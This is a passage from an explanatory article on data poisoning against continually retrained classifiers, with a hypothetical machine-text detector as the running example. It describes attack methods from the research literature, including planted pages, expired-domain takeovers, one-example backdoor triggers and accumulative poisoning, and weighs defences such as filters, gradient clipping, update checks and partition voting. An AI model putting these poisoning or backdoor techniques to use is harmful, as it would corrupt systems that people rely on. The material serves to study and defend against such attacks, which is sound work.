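Here ε is the poisoned share, while C and a depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained. In the simplest theory, a is 2, because the poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and near the model's best setting the damage grows with the square of that distance. Cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth.

The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues built a simplified model to explain how they could arise. Its result depends on how many clean examples each feature has. If every feature has plenty, they dilute the poison. If a feature has only a few, a single poisoned example can outweigh them. In one version of the model, cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 cuts the damage by a factor of 100 in the first case but only by a factor of 10 in the second. Many words and subjects also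 appear only a few times in detectors' training data, so a small share of poison may do more harm than the simplest theory predicts.

### Changing a single verdict

Some attackers want to get only one text misclassified. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied the minimum number of training labels an attacker would have to change to reverse a linear classifier's decision on a chosen item. They proved that finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, which makes it impractical for large datasets, so their program calculates an upper and a lower bound.

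Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from 1% to 31% of the training labels. It was lowest for handwritten digits, where changing two labels was enough to make the classifier read one particular 0 as a 4. The bound was usually higher for text. When the classifier had to detect hate speech in posts from a white supremacist forum, the average was 9% or 11%, depending on how it represented the text. For short texts from Twitter, the average was over 20%.

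These figures could be too high or too low. The true minimum may be far lower, since the average lower bound was less than one label for 11 of the 15 datasets. But when Gupta and colleagues changed the labels their program had picked and retrained the hate-speech classifiers, the classifiers gave the desired classification only 54% to 61% of the time. Their attacker can also change any label in the training set, while someone who publishes pages can only add to it.

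Success also varies widely between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, poisoned 1% of the training images to try to make image classifiers mistake 100 pictures of planes for each of nine other things. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the 900 combinations of picture and wrong label succeeded in all eight attempts, while 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time. Pictures that the classifier had judged correctly throughout clean training were the hardest to attack. If the same is true of text, the articles most at risk are those whose verdicts already change from one training run to the next, and an operator can find them without knowing anything about the attacker.

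Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, worked out what an attacker can achieve in the worst case. Their attacker sees all the training data and the target, and may alter a share η of the examples. The best possible learning method then has an extra error rate on the target of about

√(dη)

up to a maximum of 1, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The number d, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the model is. It is the largest number of items to which the model could assign labels in every possible combination.

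The role of d follows the same logic as the table above. If there are 100 unrelated kinds of page, all equally common, an attacker who alters 0.1% of all pages, choosing only pages of the target's kind, controls 10% of that kind. The square root comes from cases where the correct label is close to a coin toss. As the chance of a given label rises from slightly below half to slightly above, the detector has to switch its verdict at some point, and near that point a little poison can change the verdict.

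Collecting more data doesn't lower this limit if the attacker's share stays the same. For a linear detector with one weight per word, d is about the size of the vocabulary. At η = 1%, the formula reaches its maximum once d is 100, so it guarantees nothing for a detector with a vocabulary of thousands of words. The detector may do much better on actual web pages than in the worst case.

One training example can be enough if the attacker uses a trigger. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved this for linear classifiers and some neural networks in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, and tested it on several datasets, including one of spam and one of phishing sites. The attacker picks a random direction in the space of features. If that space has many dimensions, honest data probably vary little along this direction. The attacker adds one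 example far out in that direction, with the label they want. Training then tilts the classifier slightly towards that label along this direction. The attacker can later get the same label for any other item by moving it far enough in the same direction. In the tests, this worked on every altered item, while accuracy on unaltered ones barely changed.

The attack uses one example however large the training set is, but the proof requires that example to lie farther out as the amount of clean data grows. As with the dictionary messages, large size compensates for small number. In practice a shorter distance was often enough, and on the spam data the poisoned example lay no farther out than ordinary mail.

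An attacker might not be able to send such a message, because Peinemann and colleagues changed the numbers that describe a message. A random direction makes about half of those numbers negative, and no email contains a word a negative number of times. An attacker who publishes real text would have to find an unused direction made of actual words, such as a phrase that nobody else writes. Peinemann and colleagues also did not establish whether a filter that looks for unusual training examples would catch theirs.

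## Vetting sources and filtering pages

An operator can try to stop planted pages before the update stage by checking where each page comes from and what it contains. Source vetting means deciding which sites and pages may supply training data. Carlini and colleagues wrote that for a general web crawl, "any notion of which domains to trust is ad-hoc at best". The theory of filtering individual examples is better developed, but it mostly concerns attackers who want to ruin a whole detector.

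### Approved sites and reputation scores

The strictest kind of vetting is a list of approved sites. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a system that retrieves web documents to answer questions. The system looks up each site's trust score in an existing dataset that merges ratings from organisations such as NewsGuard. Its stricter setting keeps only documents from sites that score at least 0.7. Sites missing from the dataset score 0, so this setting excludes good local newspapers that nobody has rated as well as hoax sites.

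That system can ignore most of the web because its stricter setting keeps only three documents. But a detector that learned human writing only from rated news sites might flag the work of bloggers and people writing in a second language as machine-generated, because they rarely appear on those sites.

Approved sites may also bar the crawler, since reputable publishers do so more often than others. Site owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may visit. Among news sites with such a file, *Is Misinformation More Open?* found that 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. On average, the reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers in the file and the misinformation sites named 0.77.

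Reputation scores can combine several signals. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) starts from two public lists of unreliable sites and adds each domain's age, its popularity, how often fact-checkers had dealt with it and whether Google's Safe Browsing service listed it as a threat. It covers 2,672 domains, all already classed as fake, unreliable, mixed, conspiracy or satire, so a network of 200 new sites would be missing until somebody noticed them.

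*CrediBench* (2025) predicts a site's credibility from the links between sites, their text and how both change over time. Its models classified sites with 85% accuracy, compared with 56% for earlier methods. But poisoned pages are rare, so most of the pages such a filter rejected would be honest. Suppose the filter were right about 85% of good sites and 85% of bad ones, and each of the invented detector's 10,000 nightly pages came from a different site. The filter would catch 85 of the 100 planted pages and reject 1,485 honest ones.

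A site's links are a poor guide to the quality of its text. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) compared text-quality scores with harmonic centrality, which measures how few links separate a site from the rest of the web. The correlation was slightly negative, at −0.119, probably because the quality classifiers were trained on English and the mix of languages differs between central and remote sites. An operator who required high scores on both measures could exclude well-connected sites in other languages.

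The clearest recent test of source scores, *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025), used a system that looks up documents instead of training on them. The researchers attached a trustworthiness rating to each paragraph, giving questionable sources three out of five, and the success rate of their poisoning attack fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. They assigned the ratings themselves, so the test shows how much good ratings help but not how an operator would get them.

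An attacker can also launder text through a well-rated source, for example by placing a guest article in a respected newspaper. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which studies poisoned memories in AI agents, cites a proof that no defence based on a text's content or lineage is sound against such laundering. The paper also warns that an attack's success rate doesn't measure how much harmless material a defence blocks.

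### New domains and new owners

Registration dates are easy to check. A rule against domains less than a year old would block most hastily built networks of sites, but also every legitimate site launched in the past year. Attackers can get around the rule by buying old domains. Carlini and colleagues note that criminals have taken over the lapsed domains of defunct banks and domains from which other websites were still loading code.

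The operator also needs to watch for changes of owner. A domain gets a new registration date if its registration lapses completely and someone else registers it, but a domain sold before it lapses keeps the old date. A sudden change of subject or hosting company may then be the only clue to the sale. If the operator treated every site with such a change as new, the detector would lose some honest newspapers as sources because they had changed owners or hosts.

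### Duplicates, comments and hidden text

Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting content only if many sites agree on it, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. But they had image captions in mind. An original article usually appears on only one site, so a detector that followed this rule would learn mostly from press releases and syndicated news.

More often, operators discard extra copies of duplicated pages. This limits an attacker who publishes one page on hundreds of domains, but the attacker can have a chatbot write hundreds of different versions. Removing duplicates also does little about injected comments. The duplicate filter in Graf and colleagues' pipeline did not change how many pages with injected comments survived, probably because the pages around the comments differed.

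The paper proposes handling comments separately, either by removing them during extraction or by filtering them more strictly than the main text. An operator could also give less weight to pages that accept comments without an account, or compare each page with an earlier copy and treat newly added comments as risky. The paper doesn't test these measures. Removing comments would take away little useful text for a detector that judges articles, but a detector that judges forum posts needs that kind of writing. Comparing copies would require a second visit to each page.

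To catch sites that show crawlers different text, the operator can fetch each page with both the crawler and an ordinary browser, but the two copies often differ for harmless reasons. At the rate Zhang measured, the operator would have to inspect or discard about 1,100 of every 10,000 pages. Training on the browser's copy would save most of these pages if the site couldn't recognise the browser by its network address, but it would take more computing time. The check wouldn't catch a content farm that shows everyone the same machine-written articles.

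### Hashes and delayed snapshots

Against attackers who buy expired domains, Carlini and colleagues recommend a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file at all. The maintainers of a dataset publish the hash H(x) of each image x when they list it. Anyone who later downloads a file x′ from the same address keeps it only if

H(x′) = H(x)

Rejecting images that don't match their original hashes stops the attack, but it also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Carlini and colleagues checked a dataset of 3.3 million images for which they had the original 2018 copies. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Looser hashes that ignore small changes would keep many of the rest, but attackers can design images to fool them.

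An operator who retrains on a list of addresses and downloads the pages again can use hashes to discard any that have changed, including old articles that a domain's new owner has rewritten. The hash should cover only the extracted article, since a hash of the whole page would change with every new advert. A page that was already poisoned when the operator first hashed it will pass every later check. Hashes also can't help with newly published pages, which a continually trained detector most needs, because there is no earlier version to compare them with.

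Carlini and colleagues also estimated how well the two timing changes they proposed would protect Wikipedia's snapshots from false edits. In their data, editors took about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, editors would therefore remove a false edit before it was copied about 90% of the time (1 − 2.5/24). Wikipedia could instead copy each article, wait, and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

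Both changes depend on editors noticing the false edit, so they give less protection to little-read articles and to languages with few editors. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, without any defences, an attacker could have got false edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles and as many as 25.3% of those in another language they studied.

For the invented detector, crawling sites in random order would take almost no extra effort and would defeat someone who changes a page for only a few minutes, when they expect the crawler to visit. It wouldn't affect an owner who leaves the planted page up all day. Ordinary websites have no volunteer editors to remove bad pages, so a waiting period helps there only if somebody else, such as a threat-listing service, identifies the site before the wait ends.

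The effect of delaying the use of scraped pages depends on how quickly each class changes and whether fresh examples are available elsewhere. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, the share of human sentences that a detector recognised fell by 12.5 percentage points over ten years of change in human writing, or about 0.1 points a month if the decline was steady. A detector of machine-written text could therefore hold back pages labelled human for three months with very little loss of accuracy. New language models change the machine-written class much faster, but the operator can generate examples from them on the day of release rather than wait to scrape them. The operator of a phishing detector can't do this because fresh examples come from the criminals' own pages, so a week's wait would leave the detector a week behind them.

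### Filters that judge the text

Filters can also examine the page itself, which makes crude poison easy to find. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes poisoned text for language models that its creators did not try to disguise, and an ordinary quality classifier rated all of it as low quality.

Plausible text is much harder to catch. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters, including a language model that judged quality, on a mathematics chatbot's training data, which mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones. Most set-ups found none of the poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means that a filter catches all the poison and nothing else. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues got poison past 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.

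These tests involved language models. Quality filters would pose a further problem for a detector's operator, because people also write badly, and a detector that never sees clumsy human prose may misclassify it. Carlini and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier research that careless filtering tends to erase the experiences of marginalised people.

### Norm, distance and slab filters

In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) analysed filters that treat each example as a point in space. Their detector is a logistic regression trained by online gradient descent only on examples that pass the filter. The attacker knows the filter and can add a limited number of examples. The labels y are +1 and −1, which here mean machine-written and human-written.

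The norm filter limits the length of the list of features x, which is the square root of the sum of their squares:

‖x‖ ≤ R

If each different word on a page counts as 1, an article with 300 of them has a norm of about 17, and the 90,000-word dictionary page from the earlier example has a norm of 300. A limit of 30 would reject the dictionary page and keep most articles.

An attacker can nevertheless steer the detector to any chosen set of weights θ* with examples that pass this filter. The permitted region is a ball around the origin, the point where every feature is zero, and a ball contains points in every direction. The attacker picks a point in the direction of θ* − θ, where θ is the detector's current set of weights, and gives it the label +1. The gradient step then moves the weights straight towards the target. Wang and colleagues proved that each step closes at least a fixed fraction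 c of the remaining distance. If the distance starts at D, then after k planted examples it is at most

D(1 − c)^k

To come within a distance ε of the target, the attacker needs about ln(D/ε) / (−ln(1 − c)) examples. If c is 10%, every 22 examples or so reduce the remaining distance to a tenth. A smaller R makes c smaller, so the attacker needs more examples, but it also makes the filter reject more legitimate pages.

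The proof assumes the attacker can choose the label and give every feature any value within the limit. Someone who publishes real pages has less control over both, and would probably need more pages.

The distance-to-centre filter compares each example with μ_y, the average of the examples that have the same label:

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ τ

The slab filter measures the distance from that average in one direction only, along the line between the averages of the two classes, μ₊ and μ₋:

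|(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)| ≤ τ

The threshold τ determines how strict each filter is. The slab filter is named for the region it accepts, a slab between two parallel planes.

An invented example shows the advantage of measuring one direction. Suppose 100 numbers describe each page, and in honest pages of either class each number varies independently around its class average with a standard deviation of 1. The two class averages are 4 apart. An honest page typically lies about 10 from its class average, because small differences in 100 directions add up. A planted page labeled "human" but located exactly at the machine-written average lies only 4 from the human average, so the distance filter would have to reject nearly all honest pages to catch it. But the planted page's slab score is 4 × 4 = 16, and a slab threshold of just under 8 would reject it while keeping about 95% of honest pages.

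The same threshold also excludes the origin, whose slab score is 4 × 2 = 8. If a filter accepts the origin and the points around it, it accepts short examples in every direction, and the attacker can approach the target as quickly as under the norm filter. The distance filter would need a threshold below 2 to exclude the origin.

In tests where the attacker tried to reverse all the detector's weights, the slab filter could block the attack while keeping 70% to 80% of clean examples. The filter suits that attack well because reversing a detector requires movement along the line between the classes. A planted page that changes only the weight of a rare name may barely move along that line, so the filter would probably let it through. Wang and colleagues left backdoors and attacks on single items to future work.

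### A trusted labeller

In another defence, the attacker supplies the text but somebody trustworthy supplies the label. Whether this works depends on where the attacker wants to move the weights. In logistic regression, an example x with the label y pushes the weights in the direction of y times x, so the labeller's rule determines which pushes are available. Wang and colleagues proved two results:

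- If the attacker can make pushes of any size, down to zero, in the direction of the target, the attack succeeds as quickly as against the norm filter.
- If all available pushes lie in a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) and none of that region lies in the direction from the starting weights to the target, no number of examples can reach the target.

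The second result protects against the most ambitious attack, which is to turn the detector into its opposite. If some set of weights w classifies every page correctly, then each correctly labelled page pushes the detector at least partly in the direction of w, so no number of these pages can reverse a detector that starts at w. But an attacker could still raise the weight of a newspaper's name with pages that really are machine-written, since the labeller would label them correctly.

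Between these two cases, small differences in the rules matter a lot. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attacker wants to raise a detector's only weight from 0.5 to 1. With a learning rate of 1 and a free choice of examples, the attacker needs just one, with the value 1.63. If the attacker can use only the value 10, the attack takes at least eight examples, and with only the value 20 it takes at least 551, because the detector already classifies such extreme examples confidently and learns little from them. If the only permitted value is 2.5, the first example raises the weight past the target to about 1.06, and further ones push it even higher.

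The researchers didn't test the labeller in practice because they had no suitable labelling rule for their datasets. An operator of a machine-text detector would have the same problem.

### When a tenth of the stream is poisoned

Wang and colleagues also tested a more realistic attacker, who sees only past examples and controls a random 10% of positions in the stream. This attacker tries to cause errors throughout the stream, not just at the end. The detector started with its weights at zero and learned from 400 examples of tumour measurements, or from 1,000 handwritten digits, pictures of bags and sandals, or film reviews. It classified the reviews, each represented by 100 numbers, as favourable or unfavourable.

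The slab filter kept errors lowest on all four datasets, and the error rate stayed low even when the attacker controlled 20% of the stream. The norm filter did worst overall, losing to the distance filter on every dataset except the film reviews. The reviews were the easiest data to poison, and under the weaker filters the attacker caused more errors than there were planted reviews. The tumour data, which had only nine features, was least affected.

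These detectors had little prior training, so the attacks may have done more harm than they would to a detector with years of clean training. The film reviews are the closest of the four to web articles, though classifying opinions is a different task from classifying authorship.

The best setting usually kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Stricter filters removed too many examples the detector needed to learn from, and looser ones let in too much poison. On the invented detector's nightly crawl, a filter that kept 90% of the 9,900 honest pages would discard 990 of them to catch at most 100 planted ones. The discarded pages would be those least like the rest, and might include the new kinds of writing that retraining was meant to teach.

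Two constructed cases show why the same share of poison can cause very different amounts of damage. In both, the filter is a norm filter with R = 1, and the attacker adds one planted example for every ten clean ones. In the first case, each example is a single number, 1 or −1, and its sign is the label. The detector can learn the whole rule from any clean example, so it quickly recovers from poisoning, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples.

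The second case has 10,000 features, and each clean example contains only one of them. A planted example can contain 1,000 features, each with a small value. As long as at least 1,000 weights are correct or at zero, one planted example lowers the sum of the weights by at least 15.8, and ten clean examples raise it by at most 5.2. The attacker has a probability above 99% of causing errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

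A detector that gives each word its own weight partly resembles the second case, because most words appear on few pages. It learns slowly about each rare word, and a planted page can contain many of them.

### Setting up the filter on clean data

The distance and slab filters need the average of each class, and Wang and colleagues calculated these from clean data that the attacker couldn't alter. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and Chaudhuri (2019) tested the filters without this protection. By adding examples to the set-up data, the attacker pulled the averages towards the origin or turned the line between them in a less useful direction.

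With one poisoned example for every five clean ones, the distance filter failed completely on the digits, the clothing pictures and the film reviews. The slab filter lost accuracy on some datasets, but each dataset still had a threshold at which the filter worked well. An operator would need other clean data to find that threshold.

Some filters are far more fragile. *SAGE* (2026), which reviews defences for image classifiers, describes one that compares new images with 100 trusted ones. A single poisoned image among the 100 made it do worse than guessing. Other methods need 1,000 clean examples. One uses 10,000 by default, and its accuracy fell from about 90% to 70% as the clean share of the data shrank from 20% towards 0.5%. Methods that need no clean examples tend to throw away a lot of good data.

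The operator of a machine-text detector can start with clean data by combining archived human text from before 2022 with text generated in-house. But the filter's averages become outdated as that text ages. If the operator never updates them, the filter will increasingly reject legitimate new writing. If the operator recalculates them every night from the pages that passed, an attacker can shift them gradually, much as with Kloft and Laskov's running average. Recalculating them from verified recent text would avoid both problems, but verified human writing is expensive.

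## Limiting how much an update can change

Some planted pages will get past any filter, so an operator may also limit how much the accepted pages can change the detector. The limit can apply to a single page, source, batch or time period. Almost every such limit also makes the detector learn more slowly from legitimate pages.

### Caps per domain and per owner

Suppose the hypothetical detector accepts at most 20 pages per domain each night, which is close to Google's old cap of 150 a week. An attacker then needs five domains to supply 1% of the 10,000 pages, or 25 domains to supply 5%.

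The protection therefore depends on the price of a domain. At an assumed $10 each, 25 domains cost $250 a year, which a content farm could easily afford. A cap per owner would be much stronger, because all 25 domains would share one allowance of 20 pages, but the operator would have to recognize that they have the same owner. Owners can keep their names out of public registration records, so the operator may have to rely on clues such as shared servers, page templates and advertising accounts. A careful attacker can avoid most of these, and thousands of unrelated small sites share a server or a template, so a match doesn't prove common ownership.

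Either kind of cap is hard to apply to blogging platforms. If the operator counts a whole platform as one domain, all its writers compete for 20 places. If each blog counts separately, an attacker can open new ones for free.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, object more generally to defences that assume a maximum number of poisoned examples. An attacker can always post more pages, or pose as many different users. Some attackers don't need many pages. If only one honest page a night mentions an obscure diet supplement, an attacker who posts 20 pages about it on a single domain that night accounts for 95% of the pages that mention it.

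### Lower learning rates

Reducing the learning rate η from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts each page's effect on the weights to a tenth. An attacker can make up for this by poisoning more pages or continuing the attack for longer.

Delaying the attacker may not help much, because in Kloft and Laskov's running average the ceiling of ν/(1 − ν) on the attacker's shift is the same however long the memory is. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data needs about 7,300 new points to get halfway to the ceiling, or about 73,000 if the learning rate is ten times lower. For a detector that takes in 10,000 pages a night, the lower rate extends the time needed from one night to about a week. The detector also takes ten times as long to follow legitimate changes in writing.

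### Gradient clipping

Clipping affects only large steps. If the gradient g is longer than a chosen limit c, the training program shortens it to c and keeps its direction:

g → g × min(1, c/‖g‖)

The 90,000-word dictionary page from the earlier example has a gradient of length 150 when the detector gives it a 0.5 probability of being machine-written. With c = 10, clipping divides the step by 15. Training on the page then raises the detector's probability that an ordinary 300-word article is machine-written from 0.1 to about 0.11, rather than to 0.33.

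Clipping has no effect on the attack on the newspaper's name. A page of 20 different words has a gradient of length 2.2 at the same probability, so an attacker can send a hundred such pages without any of them being clipped. But clipping does shorten some useful steps. If an article written by a new language model has 300 different words and the detector gives it a probability of 0.1, the correct label produces a gradient of length 15.6, and clipping removes about a third of the step.

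The order of clipping and averaging also matters. If the program clips each page's gradient before averaging the batch, one extreme page can't change the model much. If it clips only the average, as many training programs do, an extreme page can dominate the direction of the step, and clipping then shrinks the clean pages' contributions along with the poisoned page's.

### Accumulated poisoning

An attacker may be able to use many small steps to prepare for one harmful one. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) developed this attack in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*. It relies on an approximation. Let L be the model's loss on test data, g_test the gradient of that loss, and g the gradient of the next training batch. A training step changes L by about

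−η (g_test · g)

Normally a batch's gradient and g_test point in roughly the same direction, so their dot product is positive and the loss falls. The attacker alters a series of batches so that the model drifts to weights where the next batch's gradient will point against g_test. Each altered batch must also keep the model accurate, so that nobody monitoring accuracy notices. The damage happens in a single step, when the model trains on the final batch.

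Pang and colleagues tested this on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They first trained a network on clean images for 40 passes, to 83.4% accuracy. The attacker, who knew the model's weights at every step, then altered pixels by up to a tenth of their range and stopped preparing the model if accuracy fell below about 80%. A poisoned final batch lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without preparation and by 11.0 points after it, from 81.2% to 70.1%. Even a clean final batch lowered the prepared model's accuracy by about 4 points. When the attacker altered only 10% of the data, the final step still lowered accuracy by up to 6.2 points.

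The paper's most dramatic result, a fall in accuracy from 82.1% to 27.7% in one step, comes from federated learning, where many devices train on their own data and send the resulting updates to a central server. The attacker there alters the updates directly, which someone who publishes web pages can't do. But the experiment shows how clipping performs against an attacker who plans for it. The table gives accuracy after the final update.

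| Limit on gradient length | Poisoned final update alone | Clean final update after 1,000 preparatory steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 83.4% | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 81.0% |

A limit of 1 stopped the simple attack completely but let the prepared one reduce accuracy by more than a tenth. A limit of 0.1 nearly stopped both, though a stronger version of the preparation still cut accuracy to 76.6%. Tight limits also slowed ordinary learning. In the online-learning test, Pang and colleagues ran four standard checks for unusual examples, and the preparatory images scored as more normal than ordinary poisoned images on all four.

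This attack would be hard to carry out on the invented detector. The attacker would have to tune each batch to the current weights, but an outsider sees at most the version released each morning, and the detector takes about 1,250 steps between releases. The pipeline shuffles the pages, so the attacker can't choose which ones arrive last. Text also has no exact equivalent of small pixel adjustments.

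*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a later defense that exploits the attack's dependence on the current weights. It runs each new example through both the current model and an older version, because poison tuned to the current model tends to get a noticeably different output from the old one. It then adjusts suspicious images to make them less harmful. An operator who works with articles would probably have to set suspicious ones aside instead.

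In Zhu and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, the final batch lowered an undefended model's accuracy by 25.3 percentage points. The drop was 4.6 points with gradient clipping and 3.8 with the new method, so clipping alone gave most of the benefit. Neither defence prevented the earlier losses during preparation. Over the whole test, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 75.1% with clipping and to 77.3% with the new method.

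An attacker who knows about the comparison can design poison to pass it, but that poison does less damage. As the attacker put more weight on hiding, the damage from the final batch to an undefended model shrank from 30.0 points to 5.4. The comparison also depends on which old version is used. With one type of network, poisoned images scored about the same as clean ones, or lower, until the old version was 28 training passes behind. A poisoned page that someone wrote weeks ago, without tuning it to any particular version, might not stand out at all.

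### Robust averages

An operator can change how the updates from a batch of pages are combined, instead of limiting the length of a step. Suppose seven honest human pages in a batch of eight all contain a certain word, and each pushes the word's weight by −0.1. The eighth page is planted with the wrong label and pushes the weight by +0.9. The average push is +0.025, so the weight moves in the planted page's direction. The median is −0.1, as is a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging.

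The invented detector's 100 planted pages mostly fall into separate batches, which a median handles well. But most words appear on few pages. If only one of the eight pages in a batch contains a word, the other seven push its weight by zero, so the median is zero and the detector learns nothing about that word, whether the page is planted or honest. This would protect the name of an obscure product, but it would also keep the detector from learning new vocabulary. A neural detector has less of this problem because each page affects most of its weights, but text from a new language model may still look like an outlier in every batch until it becomes common.

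*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) mentions a robust training method that provably produces a model close to the one clean data would have produced. The proof relies on assumptions about the distribution of the clean data that are hard to check on the open web, and it doesn't guarantee how that model will classify any particular text.

### Penalties for moving far from the previous weights

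In the family of penalised methods that Hu and Duan analyse, the new weights θ(t) are the ones that minimise

L_t(θ) + ½ ‖θ − θ(t−1)‖²_H

L_t is the average loss on the new batch, and H is a matrix that sets the penalty for moving the weights in each direction. A large penalty protects weights that mattered for earlier data, and an infinite penalty in all directions freezes the model.

The penalty restarts from the latest version every night, so an attacker who keeps pushing the same way can move the detector a long distance in small steps. Hu and Duan prove this with a model that has only one weight. Suppose the attacker shifts the data in every batch by Δ, and let e(t) be the weight's average error after batch t. With a constant penalty h,

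e(t) = c·e(t−1) + (1 − c)·Δ, where c = h/(1 + h)

If the weight starts out correct, its error after T batches is Δ(1 − c^T). With Δ = 1 and h = 9, the error is 0.995 after 50 batches. With h = 99, it is only 0.39 after 50 batches but reaches 0.993 after 500. Any rule that keeps learning ends up at the attacker's value. A penalty that rises fast enough could stop the weight short of Δ, but it would also prevent the weight from ever fully correcting an error it had at the start.

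The full theory classifies attacks by their frequency, their size, and whether they shift the data. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned batches grows in proportion to the total number of batches, and rare if it stays below a fixed number. It is unbounded if the permitted size of each alteration grows at least as fast as the number of batches, and bounded if it grows more slowly. It shifts the data if the alterations have a nonzero average, and otherwise only adds noise. The model converges if it approaches the best possible model as batches accumulate.

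| Frequency | Size | Effect on the data | Can a method in this family guarantee convergence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shift | No |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shift or noise | No |
| Rare | Unbounded | Shift or noise | Yes, with a check on updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | Noise | Yes |

Noise is easier to handle because it averages out. But averaging over T batches reduces its variance by a factor of at most T, which doesn't help if the attacker increases the variance just as fast. For bounded noise, Hu and Duan calculate which directions the attacker would do best to disturb, and penalize movement in those directions more heavily. In their tests, the model learned faster under attack with this method than with a standard penalty.

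An attack that gets 100 similar pages into every nightly crawl belongs in the table's first row, because it affects every batch, even though those pages make up only 1% of each. The damage can still be small. In the one-weight example, if 1% of the values in each batch carry the shift of 1, the batch average and the final error both move by 0.01.

### Telling poisoning from drift

The impossible cases in the first row come from a problem that affects more than penalties. Suppose people have started to write a little more like chatbots, and the pages labelled human have changed accordingly. Now suppose instead that human writing hasn't changed, but a content farm has planted machine-written pages under the label "human" that shift the averages by the same amount. If the two crawls are identical, any method that looks only at the crawl has to respond to both in the same way, so it can't both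 adapt to the real change and resist the poisoning.

Real attacks may produce clues that this argument leaves out. For instance, the changed pages may come from a few new domains, while real drift usually appears on many old ones. But an attacker who knows which clues the operator uses can imitate real drift more closely. To tell the two apart reliably, the operator needs evidence from outside the crawl, such as recent text by known human authors.

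Zhu and colleagues found that the gap between the old and current models' answers grew more on poisoned images than on photographs of house numbers, which their network hadn't trained on. House numbers are a crude stand-in for natural drift, though, and the poison was again tuned to the current model.

### A check between consecutive updates

For rare attacks, Hu and Duan propose checking the updates themselves. An unusually large update may mean that the new batch is poisoned, but it may also mean that a clean batch is correcting a model that earlier batches had poisoned. Rejecting the update would be right in the first case but would leave the model poisoned in the second.

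Their check therefore combines the last two updates to cancel the influence of the version before them. The resulting score depends almost entirely on the last two batches. If it is well above its recent average, the system discards both updates, because the score doesn't show which batch was responsible.

Hu and Duan split 50,000 training images into 100 batches and poisoned ten of the batches. The check caught every attack, on both a simple classifier and a neural network. On the simple classifier, accuracy stayed stable enough during the attack that someone monitoring only accuracy would have noticed little wrong. But the poison in that test was blatant. The attacker added 10 to each of the 768 numbers that described an image, which no one can do by publishing an article.

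The guarantee behind the check also assumes a linear model, an attacker who changes only the labels, and a correct answer that never changes, so it doesn't cover the drift that makes retraining necessary. Under those assumptions, the bound on the final error is proportional to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned batches and T is the total number of batches. With nightly updates, ten poisoned batches matter little over many years but a lot over a few months.

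The check fails against an attacker who puts the same poison in every batch, because no score then stands out from the recent average. If the operator lowers the threshold far enough to catch the poison, the system rejects nearly every batch and stops learning. Storage is also an obstacle, since the exact version stores about 3p² numbers for a model with p weights, or roughly 47 quadrillion for RoBERTa-base. Hu and Duan used an approximation for their neural network that cuts the storage to a small multiple of p.

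Another defense stores a few old images per class and mixes them into later training. In tests with rare attacks, this did better than an ordinary penalty because the stored images were clean and helped counteract the poisoned ones. With frequent attacks, it did much worse.

### Slower release

An operator can also keep training every night but deploy a new version only once a week. This limits how often an attacker's work reaches users and gives the operator time to notice a bad domain or a strange batch. It can also defeat attacks that depend on timing, such as the spammer's "watch" messages in the earlier example.

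Waiting a week to update does not dilute the poison, since 700 planted pages among the 70,000 collected over seven nights are still 1% of the data. A content farm can wait that long, but the operator may not be able to, because the detector misses much of a new language model's text until the update is released. The operator could skip the wait for urgent updates that use only examples generated in-house, since outsiders cannot plant pages among those.

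### Separate models and a vote

The limits described so far make poisoning slower or weaker. Voting lets an operator check whether a given verdict is safe, which those limits do not. Levine and Feizi's method uses a hash function, which turns each training example into a number, to assign every example to one of k groups. The operator trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on each new text. An example's group depends only on its own content, so adding or removing one example changes one group, one model and at most one vote.

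Suppose 25 models judge an article, and 18 vote "human" while 7 vote "machine-written". If an attacker adds five pages and each turns a different model, the result is still 13 to 12. A sixth page could make it 12 to 13. The verdict therefore has a certificate of five pages. In general, for two classes and an odd number of models, the certificate is half the winning margin, rounded down:

⌊(18 − 7)/2⌋ = 5

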